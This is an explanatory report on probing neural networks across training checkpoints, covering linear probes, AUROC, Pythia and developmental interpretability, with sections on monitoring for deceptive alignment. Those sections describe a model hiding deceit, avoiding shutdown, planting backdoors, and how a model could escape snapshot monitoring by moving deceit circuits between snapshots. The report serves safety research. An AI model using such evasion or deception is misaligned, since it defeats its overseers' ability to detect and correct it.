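# Tracking Structures as They Form in a Neural Network: Probing from Initialisation Through Training

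## Networks, checkpoints and probes

Probing during training is a method for following structures as they form inside a neural network. Researchers save copies of the network before training starts and at many points during it, then fit small classifiers, called probes, to the numbers inside each copy. Comparing the probes' results across copies shows roughly when the network came to represent some property of its input, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense. The method comes from interpretability research, which studies how trained networks work inside. People concerned with AI safety are interested in it because a network may also form unwanted structures, such as one that produces deceptive answers, and these might be easier to deal with while they are still small.

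### From random numbers to a trained network

A neural network consists of many small computing units. Each takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by its own weights and passes on a single number (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Speech and Language Processing*). The weights determine what the network does. Most of the networks discussed in this report are language models, which take in a text and assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word).

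Developers begin by filling the weights with random numbers. This state is the initialisation, or step 0, and the predictions at that point are worthless: if the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, the right one gets a probability of about 1 in 50,000. Training then runs a loop. The network predicts each token in a batch of text from the tokens before it, and the training program computes a loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that really came next. A probability of 1 in 50,000 means a loss of 10.8; a probability of one half means a loss of 0.7. For every weight the program also works out the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight rose slightly. Gradient descent moves each weight a little in the opposite direction:

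new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

If a weight is 0.30, its gradient is 2 and the learning rate is 0.01, the new weight is 0.28. One training step updates all the weights in this way at once, and a run may have a hundred thousand steps or more.

No step in the training loop is written in terms of grammar, facts or goals. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability for AI safety, that developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Any structure in the finished network is there because many small corrections happened to build it.

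The first stage of training, on huge amounts of ordinary text, is called pretraining. Developers then train commercial models in further stages to follow instructions, match human preferences and reason through problems with checkable answers. These stages continue to change the same weights.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a network's weights at one training step. Loading it restores the network as it was at that step, so a researcher can run the same sentence through the network from step 1,000 and from step 100,000 and compare the internal computations. A researcher can also change something and restart training from a checkpoint.

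### Activations and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and their layout makes them fairly convenient to measure. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, describe it as a set of columns, one for each token of the text. A token enters its column as a vector, that is, a list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of 12 to 96 or more blocks, and each block has two main parts. The attention layer brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feedforward layer transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their result to the vector that came in. Leaving out some rescaling, the vector h after layer n is

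h(n) = h(n−1) + attention output + feedforward output

After ten layers, the vector is the original token vector plus everything those layers have added. This running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, a matrix turns it into probabilities for the next token.

An activation is the vector that a layer produces for a given input. The token "bank" starts as the same vector in a text about a river and in a text about a loan, but a few layers later attention has mixed in the earlier words and the two activations differ. In a finished network, the weights are fixed and only the activations change with the input. Between training checkpoints the weights change too, so the same sentence produces a different activation at step 2,000 than at step 1,000.

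### Features and circuits

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in the space of activations. This means that some fixed weighted sum of the numbers in the activation vector is high when the property is present and low when it is absent. In a well-known example, researchers found a direction in the residual stream of chat models along which they can push the model towards or away from refusing a request. Barez and colleagues count something as a feature only if changing it also changes the model's behaviour. This is stricter than common usage, which often includes directions that only correlate with a property.

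Single units would be simpler to study than directions, but many respond to several unrelated things. One explanation is that networks store more features than their vectors have dimensions, so features have to share units. Not every property lies along a straight direction. Barez and colleagues list several counterexamples and treat linearity as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

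A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out one computation. An attention layer contains several heads that work side by side, and the standard small example of a circuit uses two heads from different layers. Suppose a text mentions Ada Lovelace and later reaches the word "Ada" again. At the position of "Lovelace", a head in an early layer adds information about the previous token, "Ada", to the residual stream. At the second "Ada", a head in a later layer matches the current token against this information, finds the position of "Lovelace" and raises the probability of "Lovelace" as the next token. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes the general pattern, in which a first-layer head writes to the residual stream and a second-layer head reads the result and writes its own output.

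The current use of the terms "feature" and "circuit" comes largely from *Zoom In*, a 2020 essay by Chris Olah's interpretability team at OpenAI. According to *a technical primer on mechanistic interpretability*, the essay made speculative claims about features and circuits in neural networks.

### The linear probe

A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as its input and predicts one property. The linear probe is the simplest and the most common:

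p = sigmoid(w·a + b)

Here a is the activation, w is a list of numbers of the same length, and b is a single number. w·a means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), maps the total z to a number between 0 and 1, so p can serve as the estimated probability that the property is present.

To fit a probe, a researcher collects inputs with known labels, such as sentences in the past tense and sentences in other tenses. The researcher runs them through the network, stores the activations from one layer and adjusts w and b by gradient descent until p matches the labels as closely as possible. The network's own weights stay fixed. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) likewise train only the probe. They first rescale each entry of a by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation.

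The probe is deliberately linear. A more flexible classifier could compute the property from information scattered across the activations, so its success would be weak evidence of how the network stores anything. A linear probe can only take a weighted sum of the activations, so it succeeds only where a single direction separates the two groups.

Suppose a layer produces only two numbers for each input, and fitting a probe on a few hundred labelled sentences gives w = (2, −1) and b = −1. The researcher then tests the probe on six new sentences.

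| Sentence | Past tense? | Activation a | w·a + b | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | (2, 1) | 2 | 0.88 |
| B | yes | (1.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| C | yes | (1, 1) | 0 | 0.50 |
| D | no | (1, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| E | no | (0.5, 1) | −1 | 0.27 |
| F | no | (0, 1) | −2 | 0.12 |

On graph paper, the probe's boundary is the straight line 2a₁ − a₂ = 1. Sentences on one side score above 0.5, and those on the other side score below it. C is exactly on the line, and D is slightly on the wrong side.

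AUROC, the usual score for a probe, is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with a tie counting as half. It stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots correct detections against false alarms. For example, three positives (A, B and C) and three negatives (D, E and F) make nine pairs. If A and B score higher than all three negatives, and C scores higher than E and F but lower than D, then the positive scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, and the AUROC is 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

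AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not on the cut-off. If b were −4 instead of −1, all six sentences would score below 0.5 and the probe would label them all "not past tense", which is right for only half of them. The AUROC would still be 0.89. This makes AUROC useful for comparing checkpoints, where scores may drift up or down together. However, someone still has to choose a threshold before a probe with a high AUROC can be used as an alarm.

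Goel and colleagues wrote multi-step arithmetic problems, planted a wrong intermediate answer in some of them, and trained probes to detect the planted error at the last token of the prompt. Before the first layer, the AUROC was exactly 0.5, because the last token is the same in both versions and no layer has yet brought in information from the earlier text. It rose by about 0.4 after a single layer. At the best layer, and with averaging over all the tokens where that helped, the probes exceeded 0.98 in all five models tested. The same probes were nearly useless for predicting whether the model's final answer would be wrong, which is an early hint that a property a probe can read may have little to do with the model's later behaviour.

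### Alain and Bengio's thermometers

The name and the basic method come from Alain and Bengio's *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016), which proposed attaching a linear classifier to every layer of an image-recognition network. It compared the classifiers to thermometers taking readings in many places at once. Each probe computes softmax(Wh + b), where h is the activation, which extends the formula above to more than two classes. Fitting it is a convex problem, so gradient descent can't get stuck in a minimum that isn't the lowest. Around the same time, computational linguists were similarly testing whether they could recover word classes or sentence length from a layer's activations.

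Alain and Bengio probed a small network for recognising handwritten digits before and after training. A linear probe got about 8 per cent of digits wrong on the raw image, but only about 2 per cent wrong on activations deeper in the untrained network, whose weights were still random. Most of the improvement came at the first ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero. Random mixing followed by such an operation can spread the classes out so that a straight line separates them more easily. A good probe score therefore doesn't prove that training has built anything, and a score from a later checkpoint means little without the score at initialisation for comparison.

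They also probed ResNet-50, a much deeper network already trained to sort photographs into a thousand classes. The probes' error fell from 99 per cent at the input to 31 per cent at the last of 16 blocks, with one trivial reversal. No layer can add information about the photograph that was absent from the layer before, but later layers can put that information into a form that a linear probe can use. For example, the pixels of a picture of a lion already determine that it shows a lion, but a weighted sum of pixels will not reveal it. A linear probe therefore measures how accessible a property is, rather than whether the information is present at all.

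The paper already describes probing over time as a way to see how training is progressing. It notes that readings could be taken at many moments for a third network, Inception v3, but reports them for only one, about two weeks into training. A long series of readings requires many saved checkpoints, and for years few outsiders had access to such a set for a large language model.

### The Pythia models

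Most of the later studies use Pythia, a family of language models that the research group EleutherAI made for this sort of work. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained transformers of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters (weights and similar trainable numbers). They trained each size once on the Pile, a public collection of English text, and once on a version with near-duplicates removed. Models trained on the same version of the Pile received the same data in the same order, and anyone can look up which text was used at which step.

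| Model | Layers | Width of the residual stream | Numbers in one linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6 | 512 | 513 |
| 160M | 12 | 768 | 769 |
| 410M | 24 | 1,024 | 1,025 |
| 1.0B | 16 | 2,048 | 2,049 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 2,048 | 2,049 |
| 2.8B | 32 | 2,560 | 2,561 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 4,096 | 4,097 |
| 12B | 36 | 5,120 | 5,121 |

The last column is the width plus one, where the extra one is for b. Even for the largest model, a probe is far smaller than the network it measures.

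Every model has 154 public checkpoints: step 0 (the random initialisation), steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128, 256 and 512, and then every 1,000 steps from step 1,000 to the end of the run at step 143,000 (model card for EleutherAI's *pythia 70m*). Each step covers about 2.1 million tokens, and the whole run about 300 billion.

The spacing of the checkpoints limits which changes a later study can detect. Eleven of the 154 checkpoints were saved by step 512, when a model has read roughly a billion tokens, less than half a per cent of its training. This close spacing is useful because early changes tend to be fast. After step 1,000, the checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so a study would miss a structure that appeared at step 20,100 and was gone by step 20,900, and could date a sudden change only to within 1,000 steps.

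Biderman and colleagues used checkpoints in two ways. First, they compared checkpoints and found that after step 65,000, about 45 per cent of the way through training, models with at least 2.8 billion parameters began to do better on questions whose terms were frequent in the training data. This link was absent at earlier checkpoints and largely absent in smaller models. Second, they reran the last 7 per cent and the last 21 per cent of training with most pronouns changed to feminine ones, which reduced the models' measured gender bias on the targeted benchmark. The reruns give stronger evidence about cause than the comparison does, because they differ from the original training only in the text that the researchers altered.

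One run is not enough to tell whether a structure forms at a given step consistently or by chance. EleutherAI has since published repeat runs with other random seeds, which change the starting weights and the order of the data. The *PolyPythias* collection includes nine repeats of a very small model with 14 million parameters, and *pythia 160m seed1* repeats a model size from the original family, with the same 154 checkpoints. All of these runs stop at the end of pretraining, so they have no checkpoints from instruction tuning or reinforcement learning. Even the largest Pythia model is small beside current commercial systems, some of which have trillions of parameters.

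## The case for watching a network from the start of training

Most interpretability research examines networks after training has ended. Researchers could instead attach many small probes at initialisation, read them throughout training, and follow each structure from its first trace. If a structure turned out to be unwanted, developers would find out early enough to stop the run or return to an earlier checkpoint.

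The Pythia model with 410 million parameters has 24 layers, so one linear probe per layer for each of 50 properties makes 1,200 probes. Together they have about 1.2 million parameters, or 0.3 per cent as many as the network. Even a random network makes some properties readable, so the readings at step 0 serve as a baseline. At every later checkpoint, researchers look for probes whose readings have risen above their baseline. They then track whether the rise continues or spreads to other layers, and whether the structure behind it begins to affect the output.

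The scheme rests on three premises, and each could be false while the others are true:

- Structures begin small and simple.
- They grow gradually enough for someone to follow them from one checkpoint to the next.
- Knowing the earlier state of a structure makes its later state easier to read.

The scheme has no single author. Several people have argued for parts of it, mostly on AI safety forums, and some of them doubt other parts.

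### Deception and its precursors

Much of the safety argument comes from Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher now at Anthropic. In a 2019 forum discussion about whether interpretability tools could expose a deceptive model, Hubinger said that if someone can hand you any model and you have to work out whether it is deceptive, "you've already lost". Hubinger argued that developers should instead steer training away from such models. A model has no reason to deceive its trainers for later gain unless it has a goal beyond its current task, so developers could look for this simpler property and act as soon as it appears. The other side in the discussion found Hubinger too pessimistic about finished models, and thought a detector trained on a model's internals might work well unless the model was much smarter than its overseers. Both sides agreed that monitoring the model during training would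 add safety.

Hubinger's *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (2022) develops the idea into eight levels of understanding. The main concern is deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training as a means to some other goal.

| | Inspecting a model | Understanding how training built it | Tools that keep working when developers train against them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some parts of the model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
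| The whole model, if it isn't deceptive | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
| The whole model, even if it is deceptive | no separate level | Level 7 | Level 8 |

A researcher who asks what an attention head does has already picked the part to study. Asking whether there is a plan to deceive anywhere in a model concerns the whole model, so the answer can be wrong because of a single part that nobody has examined.

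The middle column is the relevant one for probing during training. Level 2 means understanding most of the important updates and intermediate models, including which property of the data or the loss caused a structure to develop. Level 2 requires level 1, because nobody can explain how a network changed without understanding it at one moment or more. Hubinger's example of progress was the discovery that attention heads of the Ada Lovelace kind form in a short burst in essentially all transformer language models. At level 5, developers could reliably see a misaligned goal develop in a model that wasn't hiding it, and at level 7 they could see deceptive alignment develop.

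Hubinger does not give inspecting a finished deceptive model its own level, because he expects it to be about as hard as level 7. The only way to understand such a model may be to follow its training closely enough to see it planning how to evade the tools. This is a bold version of the premise that knowing a network's history makes its later state readable. It is a guess about future systems, and no experiment supports it.

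A set of probes is a level 2 tool at best. Each probe shows whether one property that someone thought to look for is readable in one place. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a joint list from many researchers, warns that probes need carefully chosen data for well-defined concepts, and that they detect correlations rather than causes. Adding a thousand more probes wouldn't establish that a network contains no deception, because they would still cover only the properties and places we chose to check.

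Developers who have reached level 5 but not level 7 can't tell whether their model is deceptive, so they don't know whether their tools work on a deceptive model. Hubinger suggests precursor checking, which means looking for something that has to be present before deception can be. The example in the tech tree is how far ahead a model plans. If deception needs long-term planning, developers can check for long-term planning before the model has any motive to conceal it. The check fails if deception can arise without the precursor. Hubinger concedes that this may be true of long-term planning, because a model with a short horizon might cooperate with future versions of itself and behave much like a long-term planner.

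In *Monitoring for deceptive alignment* (2022), Hubinger asked OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic to commit to looking for deceptive alignment and its precursors. Precursors would include a model trained to be helpful that begins to avoid being shut down, or one that gives a worse answer now to help more later. Hubinger also notes that a deceptively aligned model need not be thinking about deception. A model that has never had an opportunity to seize power may have no plan for one, just as a factory cleaning robot has no plan for what to do in a jungle, yet may still take the opportunity when it comes. This is a problem for anyone who relies on probes, because there would be no early plan for a probe to find.

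In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger again calls for using interpretability to monitor for misalignment during training. This is now part of a longer list of proposals, which includes deliberately building misaligned models for study and testing ways of overseeing systems smarter than people.

### Sudden changes

Checking for precursors helps only if they appear some time before the structure itself. Critics, including some who favour studying training, challenge the premise of gradual growth most strongly on this point.

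In *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2023) proposed organising the whole study of training around phase transitions, which are rapid qualitative changes in a network. Researchers would find each transition, work out which weights it involved and interpret what it added, instead of interpreting the finished network all at once. The name comes from developmental biology, which explains an organism through the steps by which it grows from an embryo. In the best case, developers could step in before a dangerous capability formed, or stop the run when they detected the transition.

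The mathematics comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics founded by Sumio Watanabe. A Bayesian learner doesn't hold a single set of weights. It holds a probability distribution over all possible sets, and most of the probability goes to the region with the lowest free energy. For a region of similar networks this is approximately

free energy = n·L + λ·log n

where n is the number of training examples, L is the lowest loss in the region, and λ, the learning coefficient, measures how complex the region's networks are. Suppose a complex solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a simple one, but a λ that is 10 higher. The simple solution has the lower free energy until 0.01·n equals 10·log n, which happens at about 9,100 examples. After that the complex one does. The learner therefore jumps from one kind of network to another, although neither kind has changed.

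Real training is different, because gradient descent moves one set of weights along one path. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that most of the sudden changes people see in training correspond to transitions in the theory. Vanessa Kosoy, who otherwise thinks highly of the agenda, later named the link between ideal Bayesian learning and gradient descent as one of its missing pieces. A commenter on *Announcing Timaeus* (2023), the post that introduced the group's research organisation, objected that people often say "phase transition" when they have only seen an S-shaped loss curve. The respondent acknowledged that nobody had yet established Bayesian phase transitions in networks beyond toy size, but thought it reasonable to expect that they exist.

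John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thought that Hoogland and colleagues had undersold their case. He commented that transitions matter most for safety because extrapolation fails there. Between transitions, a network changes slowly, so anyone watching can see where its behaviour is heading and has plenty of warning.

This is a good reason to study transitions, but it is a bad sign for gradual tracking, which works best when it is least needed. If a probe's AUROC climbs from 0.55 to 0.95 over twenty checkpoints, researchers have time to investigate. If the same climb happens between one checkpoint and the next, they can't detect the structure until it has fully formed.

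One reply is to save more often. A developer who controls the run could save every 50 steps, which would divide a 600-step change into twelve stages. The other reply is that a sudden change in behaviour may follow a slow internal one. In the same comment thread, Mikhail Samin suggested that gradient descent may gradually build an algorithm that has little influence on the output, and that performance jumps only once the algorithm is accurate enough to be useful. Daniel Murfet, who co-wrote the proposal, found this reasonable and added that performance is a lagging indicator. In toy models, the learning coefficient had seemed to show that a transition was under way before performance did, but Murfet didn't know whether it would do so early enough to catch a structure when it starts.

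Nor is it certain that transitions cover enough of what a network learns. Hoogland and colleagues list four ways in which their programme could fail:

- Too few of the important structures form in transitions.
- Transitions happen so constantly that nobody can sort through them.
- Each one involves most of the network, so researchers have to reinterpret everything every time.
- The structures that form in transitions don't add up to an understanding of the final model.

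Slow growth would be good news for a probing scheme, which depends on it. Timaeus said in its first progress update, *Timaeus's First Four Months*, that it didn't expect all structure to form in discrete stages, but that enough of the important structure does to make the approach viable.

By 2025 the group's position had softened somewhat. Hoogland's *Developmental interpretability ≠ interpretability-over-time* (2025) separates the original agenda, which depends on singular learning theory, from the broader practice of applying any interpretability tool at many checkpoints. Probing from initialisation belongs to the broader practice. Hoogland also explains that the focus on development was partly a matter of convenience. You can learn little from the learning coefficient of one network, which is a single number, but its values over a whole training run form a curve. With better tools, the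 group can now often work without the curve. This weakens the claim that training history is indispensable, although Hoogland says the group's plan for making AI safer still centres on development.

### What history adds to a finished network

Murfet had already expressed a similar doubt in 2023, guessing that the information needed to understand a structure is present at the transition itself. If so, researchers don't need to rewind training and examine the structure forming one step at a time. The opposing case comes mainly from Naomi Saphra, who has studied the training of language models for over a decade.

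Saphra's *Interpretability Creationism* (2023), an essay in The Gradient, compares the study of finished networks with biology before Darwin. Birds that feed cuckoo chicks are being tricked, but only the history of the two species shows this, and Europeans once thought the birds were generous hosts. Researchers can misread a finished network in the same way. A structure in it may be left over from early training and no longer used, like the human tailbone. It may also have depended on another structure forming first, as complex eyes depended on simple light sensing.

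One of Saphra's examples concerns grammar. In some language models, words that are close together in a sentence's grammatical structure also have similar activations. The model may be grouping words by grammar, or the similarity may arise only because the words often occur together, as in "football match". It is hard to tell which from the finished network alone. Earlier checkpoints help, because networks learn relations between nearby words first, and learn longer relations more easily when they can build them from short, familiar phrases, as one would expect if the model builds up grammatical structure.

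Saphra made the same argument in a 2025 interview, Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, with an example from image recognition. Some networks have single units that respond strongly only to one class of picture, such as cats. When researchers prevented such units from developing during training, performance improved, even though the units seem necessary. Saphra says that if a structure is responsible for an ability, the two should arise together. In one kind of language model, an internal structure developed immediately before the model got much better at certain difficult points of grammar.

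Saphra acknowledges that this approach has limits. Observing training doesn't establish causes, so researchers have to intervene, just as biologists who study antibiotic resistance have to expose bacteria to antibiotics. Simple claims, such as that a certain unit responds to a certain property, don't require looking at training history. Vestigial structures are also a problem for an alarm, because a probe can keep scoring well on a structure that no longer does anything.

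A more radical proposal is to record every change to the weights. *Training Process Transparency through Gradient Interpretability* (2023) describes a trial on a language model with three layers and 12.2 million parameters. At each step, the experimenters calculated how much each piece of training text had moved each weight. They kept only the largest movements and looked for words that were unusually common in the texts responsible. One unit's weights moved sharply whenever the text contained the word "war". When the experimenters switched that unit off, the model's prediction changed in 56 per cent of the 232 cases where it predicted "war" either before or after. Most of these changes were to "war", so the unit had been suppressing the word. The unit didn't stand out when the experimenters looked at activations alone, so in this case the training record revealed something they would have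 missed.

The method did much worse in the early layers. Switching off one unit in the first layer changed the predictions for 330 different words, but the method had identified only eight of them. It also needs a lot of storage. The records for this tiny model took up 882 gigabytes, even without the weights that convert words to and from vectors. For the largest Pythia model, storing the weight changes from every step just once, at two bytes per number, would take about 3,400 terabytes, and storing them separately for each training text would take roughly a thousand times as much. Probes are practical because they discard nearly all of this information.

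*Training Process Transparency through Gradient Interpretability* also argues that a network's training history might sometimes be the only evidence of a defect. Cryptographers have shown that someone can plant a backdoor, a hidden response to a secret trigger, that no efficient test of the finished network will reveal. If ordinary training ever produced such a defect, developers could find it only by looking at how it formed during training. The argument is sound, but the known backdoors were planted by attackers, and it is unclear why gradient descent would ever build one by itself.

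Mechanistic interpretability tries to reverse-engineer the algorithms inside neural networks. Neel Nanda, a leading researcher in the field, told the AI safety podcast AXRP in February 2023 that "to a first order" it is entirely about the final network. The example was Nanda's own work on grokking, in which a small network first memorises its training examples and much later abruptly learns to solve new ones. Nanda put most of the effort into understanding the finished network, after which the story of its training "just fell out". However, Nanda also expected networks to have vestigial parts that might make no sense without their history, but did not know of a concrete case.

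I find this persuasive as advice on explaining a finished run, but it doesn't help someone at step 20,000 who has to decide whether to continue. That person has no final network to study, though they may have one from an earlier run. They could work out how a structure functions there, then look for its beginnings in the current run.

Nanda's approach has changed since then, but the change concerns a different question. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) reports that the interpretability team at Google DeepMind has moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems with more direct practical use. In an interview with 80,000 Hours the same year, Nanda said he was "a big convert to probes", but a researcher can favour probes and still use them mainly on finished models.

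### Does the path matter?

Using one training run to prepare for the next works only if both build the structure in a similar way. Using early readings to predict the final network requires that what forms early persists or shapes what comes later. Whether these conditions hold depends on how much the details of training affect the finished network, which is called path dependence.

A model might learn either to answer honestly or to tell users what they want to hear. Under high path dependence, whichever habit forms first does well enough that training puts little pressure on the model to learn the other. A check halfway through is then good evidence about the final model, and an early correction may last. Under low path dependence, the model ends up behaving the same way whichever habit came first. More troublingly, an honest-answering circuit might look stable for most of the run, until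 a more general and efficient circuit forms late and replaces it. The early readings would have been correct when taken, but they would not have shown developers how the final model would behave.

The evidence so far is mixed. Saphra and colleagues trained text classifiers repeatedly with different random seeds and found that the results fell into distinct clusters, which handled new kinds of input differently. The runs might have become trapped in different places, or one cluster might have been an earlier stage that its models would have left with more training. Saphra reports that, across checkpoints, models near the centre of a cluster became more firmly attached to it, while some others crossed to the better cluster. A model's early state was therefore a good guide to where it would end up in some runs but misleading in others. In the Quanta Magazine interview, Saphra said that early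 events sometimes matter a lot, and sometimes don't even when you expect them to.

Low path dependence would make early readings poor predictors of differences between final models, but a probe can still show what is in the network at the time of the reading. If all runs pass through much the same stages, developers could also study one run in detail to learn which steps to examine closely in the next. The late replacement remains a problem, and developers can guard against it only by reading the probes until training ends. Saphra points out that, in practice, companies rarely give outsiders access to intermediate checkpoints, and that having more than one run of a large model to compare is rarer still.

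### Is step 0 the right place to start?

The case for watching a network from the start depends on whether structures really begin small and simple, and whether the random network is the place to look for them. Saphra's essay supports the first premise in a general way, since language models early in training behave much like tables of which word tends to follow which, and pick up subtler linguistic patterns later. But the first trace of a structure is hard to recognise. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) tested sparse autoencoders, which split activations into many candidate features without using labels. Features from networks with random weights could score almost as well for interpretability as those from fully trained ones. An interpretable feature at step 0 may therefore reflect the input text or the network's layout, and it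 would be a mistake to treat it as the beginning of a later structure.

For deception, there is an argument for starting much later. Roger Dearnaley's *Interpreting the Learning of Deceit* (2023) comes closest to the scheme among the forum proposals, but it starts with a network that has finished pretraining. Dearnaley reasons that such a network has already learned to imitate deceit from millions of human examples. If later training produces a deceptive assistant, that assistant will probably reuse the mechanisms learned in pretraining, because building new ones from nothing is much harder.

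Researchers would therefore first locate the parts that are active when the pretrained model writes deceitful text and inactive when it writes honest text. During the next stage, in which developers train the model on human judgements of its answers, they would save snapshots at unpredictable times and check those parts in each one. The model should use them less as training proceeds, except when a user asks for something like a story about a liar. If it uses them more, Dearnaley advises abandoning the training run, because editing the model to remove the signal might only produce a form of deceit that the tools no longer recognise. To escape notice, a model would have to copy those parts elsewhere and restore the originals to their expected state between two snapshots.

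The plan depends on the model reusing existing deceit. Dearnaley accepts that a model might occasionally reinvent deceit instead, and suggests a second monitoring method for that case because reinvented deceit would develop more slowly and be clumsy at first. This again relies on the premise that structures begin small, but here the structure would form only after pretraining.

Hubinger also expects more of the risk to come from the later stages of training. At the beginning of 2024, Hubinger gave a 5 to 10 per cent chance that pretraining alone would cause catastrophic misalignment, and a 20 to 25 per cent chance that reinforcement learning (training by reward) on long tasks that involve influencing the world would cause it. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* lowers the pretraining figure to 1 to 5 per cent and still treats long-task training as the greatest worry. These are personal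 judgements, but if they are roughly right, developers who watch for unwanted goals should expect most of their alarms after pretraining, in stages that the public Pythia checkpoints don't cover.

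## How to build and run many probes during training

The same procedure works for checkpoints from pretraining and from the later stages of training:

1. Choose the properties to follow, and collect texts with a yes-or-no label for each property. Split them into training, validation and test texts.
2. Choose the layers and token positions to read.
3. Choose the steps at which to save checkpoints, including step 0.
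4. At each checkpoint, run every text through the network and store the activations.
5. For each property and layer, fit a probe on the training texts, or apply one fitted earlier.
6. Score the probe on the test texts. Store its AUROC, its weights and its score for each text.
7. Plot the readings against the training step, compare them with step 0 and investigate those that change.

The texts should stay the same throughout training. Otherwise, a rise in a probe's score could come from easier texts rather than a change in the network. Using the same texts for every property also helps, because a single run through the network at each checkpoint then serves all the probes.

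### Texts, layers and positions

On a layer of width 1,024, a linear probe trained on 1,000 texts can almost always fit the labels perfectly, even if they are random. The training set should therefore be several times larger than the width, and the probe should be judged only by its score on the test texts.

The test set also has to contain enough examples of both kinds. For a probe that has learned nothing, the standard error of the AUROC is about

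√((P + N + 1) / (12·P·N))

where P and N are the numbers of positive and negative test texts. With 500 of each, it is 0.018, so a rise from 0.50 to 0.60 is very unlikely to be chance. With 10 positives and 990 negatives it is 0.092, and the same rise means little. This is a problem for rare properties, which include most of the unwanted ones.

The choice of layer can also distort a curve. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) gave Pythia models a list of names paired with tasks, then some distracting words, then a question about one name's task. They probed for the right task at the last token of the question. For their main curves they used the same middle layer at every checkpoint. They discarded an older plot in which they had chosen the best layer by its test score, which inflates the result. Probing every layer avoids the choice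 but produces more curves to examine.

They also ran into two bookkeeping problems that are easy to prevent. They had to leave out Pythia-2.8B because some of its checkpoints had duplicate weights. Some of their saved results also lacked question identifiers, so they could count each kind of error at each checkpoint but couldn't tell whether the same questions had moved from one kind to another.

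Researchers usually probe the last token, since attention can bring information there from the whole text. Averaging over all tokens works for short texts but can dilute a brief signal in a long one. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. A linear probe that averaged over tokens missed 99 per cent of the attacks hidden in very long prompts. A small nonlinear probe that used the highest-scoring tokens missed less than 1 per cent, but it wrongly flagged about 8 per cent of harmless long prompts, compared with 0.5 per cent for the averaging probe.

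### When to save checkpoints

Changes tend to be fast early in training, so equally spaced checkpoints would give too little detail early and more than necessary later. Doubling the step number from one checkpoint to the next, as Pythia does from step 1 to step 512, shows when any change happened to within a factor of two.

Starting with too late a checkpoint can leave a question unanswerable. Ravulapalli and Chadha wanted to know whether a probe could read the pairing of name and task before Pythia-1.4B began to answer correctly. At their first checkpoint, the probe was already right 26 per cent of the time, against 17 per cent for guessing among the six tasks in the list. Its accuracy had begun to rise before that checkpoint, and they couldn't tell when.

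A developer who saves a checkpoint every 50 steps can find when a property appears without probing every checkpoint. Suppose the probes show a jump between steps 20,000 and 21,000. Probing the checkpoint halfway between them, then repeatedly halving the remaining interval, finds the 50-step window in about five more readings, as long as the property appears only once. Storing only the activations takes less space than storing whole checkpoints, but then nobody can run a new text through the earlier versions of the model.

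### Refitted, frozen and updated probes

A refitted probe is trained from scratch at every checkpoint. A frozen probe is trained at one checkpoint and applied unchanged to the others. A continuously updated probe keeps its weights and trains a little further as the network changes. The readings from these three types of probe can change for different reasons.

| Probe | A rise can mean | A fall can mean |
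|---|---|---|
| Refitted | The property has become easier to read with a weighted sum | The property has become harder to read, or the network now stores it in a nonlinear form |
| Frozen | The representation has moved closer to the form it had when the probe was fitted | The network has lost the property, or represents it along a different direction |
| Updated | The property has become easier to read, or the probe has caught up with the network | The property has become harder to read, or the network is changing faster than the probe can follow |

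A frozen probe can fail completely even when the network still separates the positive and negative examples as well as before. Suppose the average activations of the two classes are 3 standard deviations apart, with the same amount of noise in every direction. If training turns the line between them by an angle θ, the frozen probe's AUROC becomes Φ(3·cos θ/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At 90° this is 0.5, which is chance. Refitting the probe corrects for the turn.

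| Rotation | Frozen probe's AUROC | Refitted probe's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 30° | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 60° | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| 80° | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| 90° | 0.50 | 0.98 |

Such a rotation doesn't have to change the network's behaviour, because later layers can adjust to it. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) proves that if two models produce the same outputs, then under mild conditions their last-layer activations differ only by an invertible affine map, which can rotate, stretch and shift them. If the map is h′ = A·h, a probe with weights (A⁻¹)ᵀ·w gives the new activation the same score that w gave the old one. Two checkpoints of a network in training don't produce the same outputs, but an approximate version of the theorem covers models whose outputs nearly agree.

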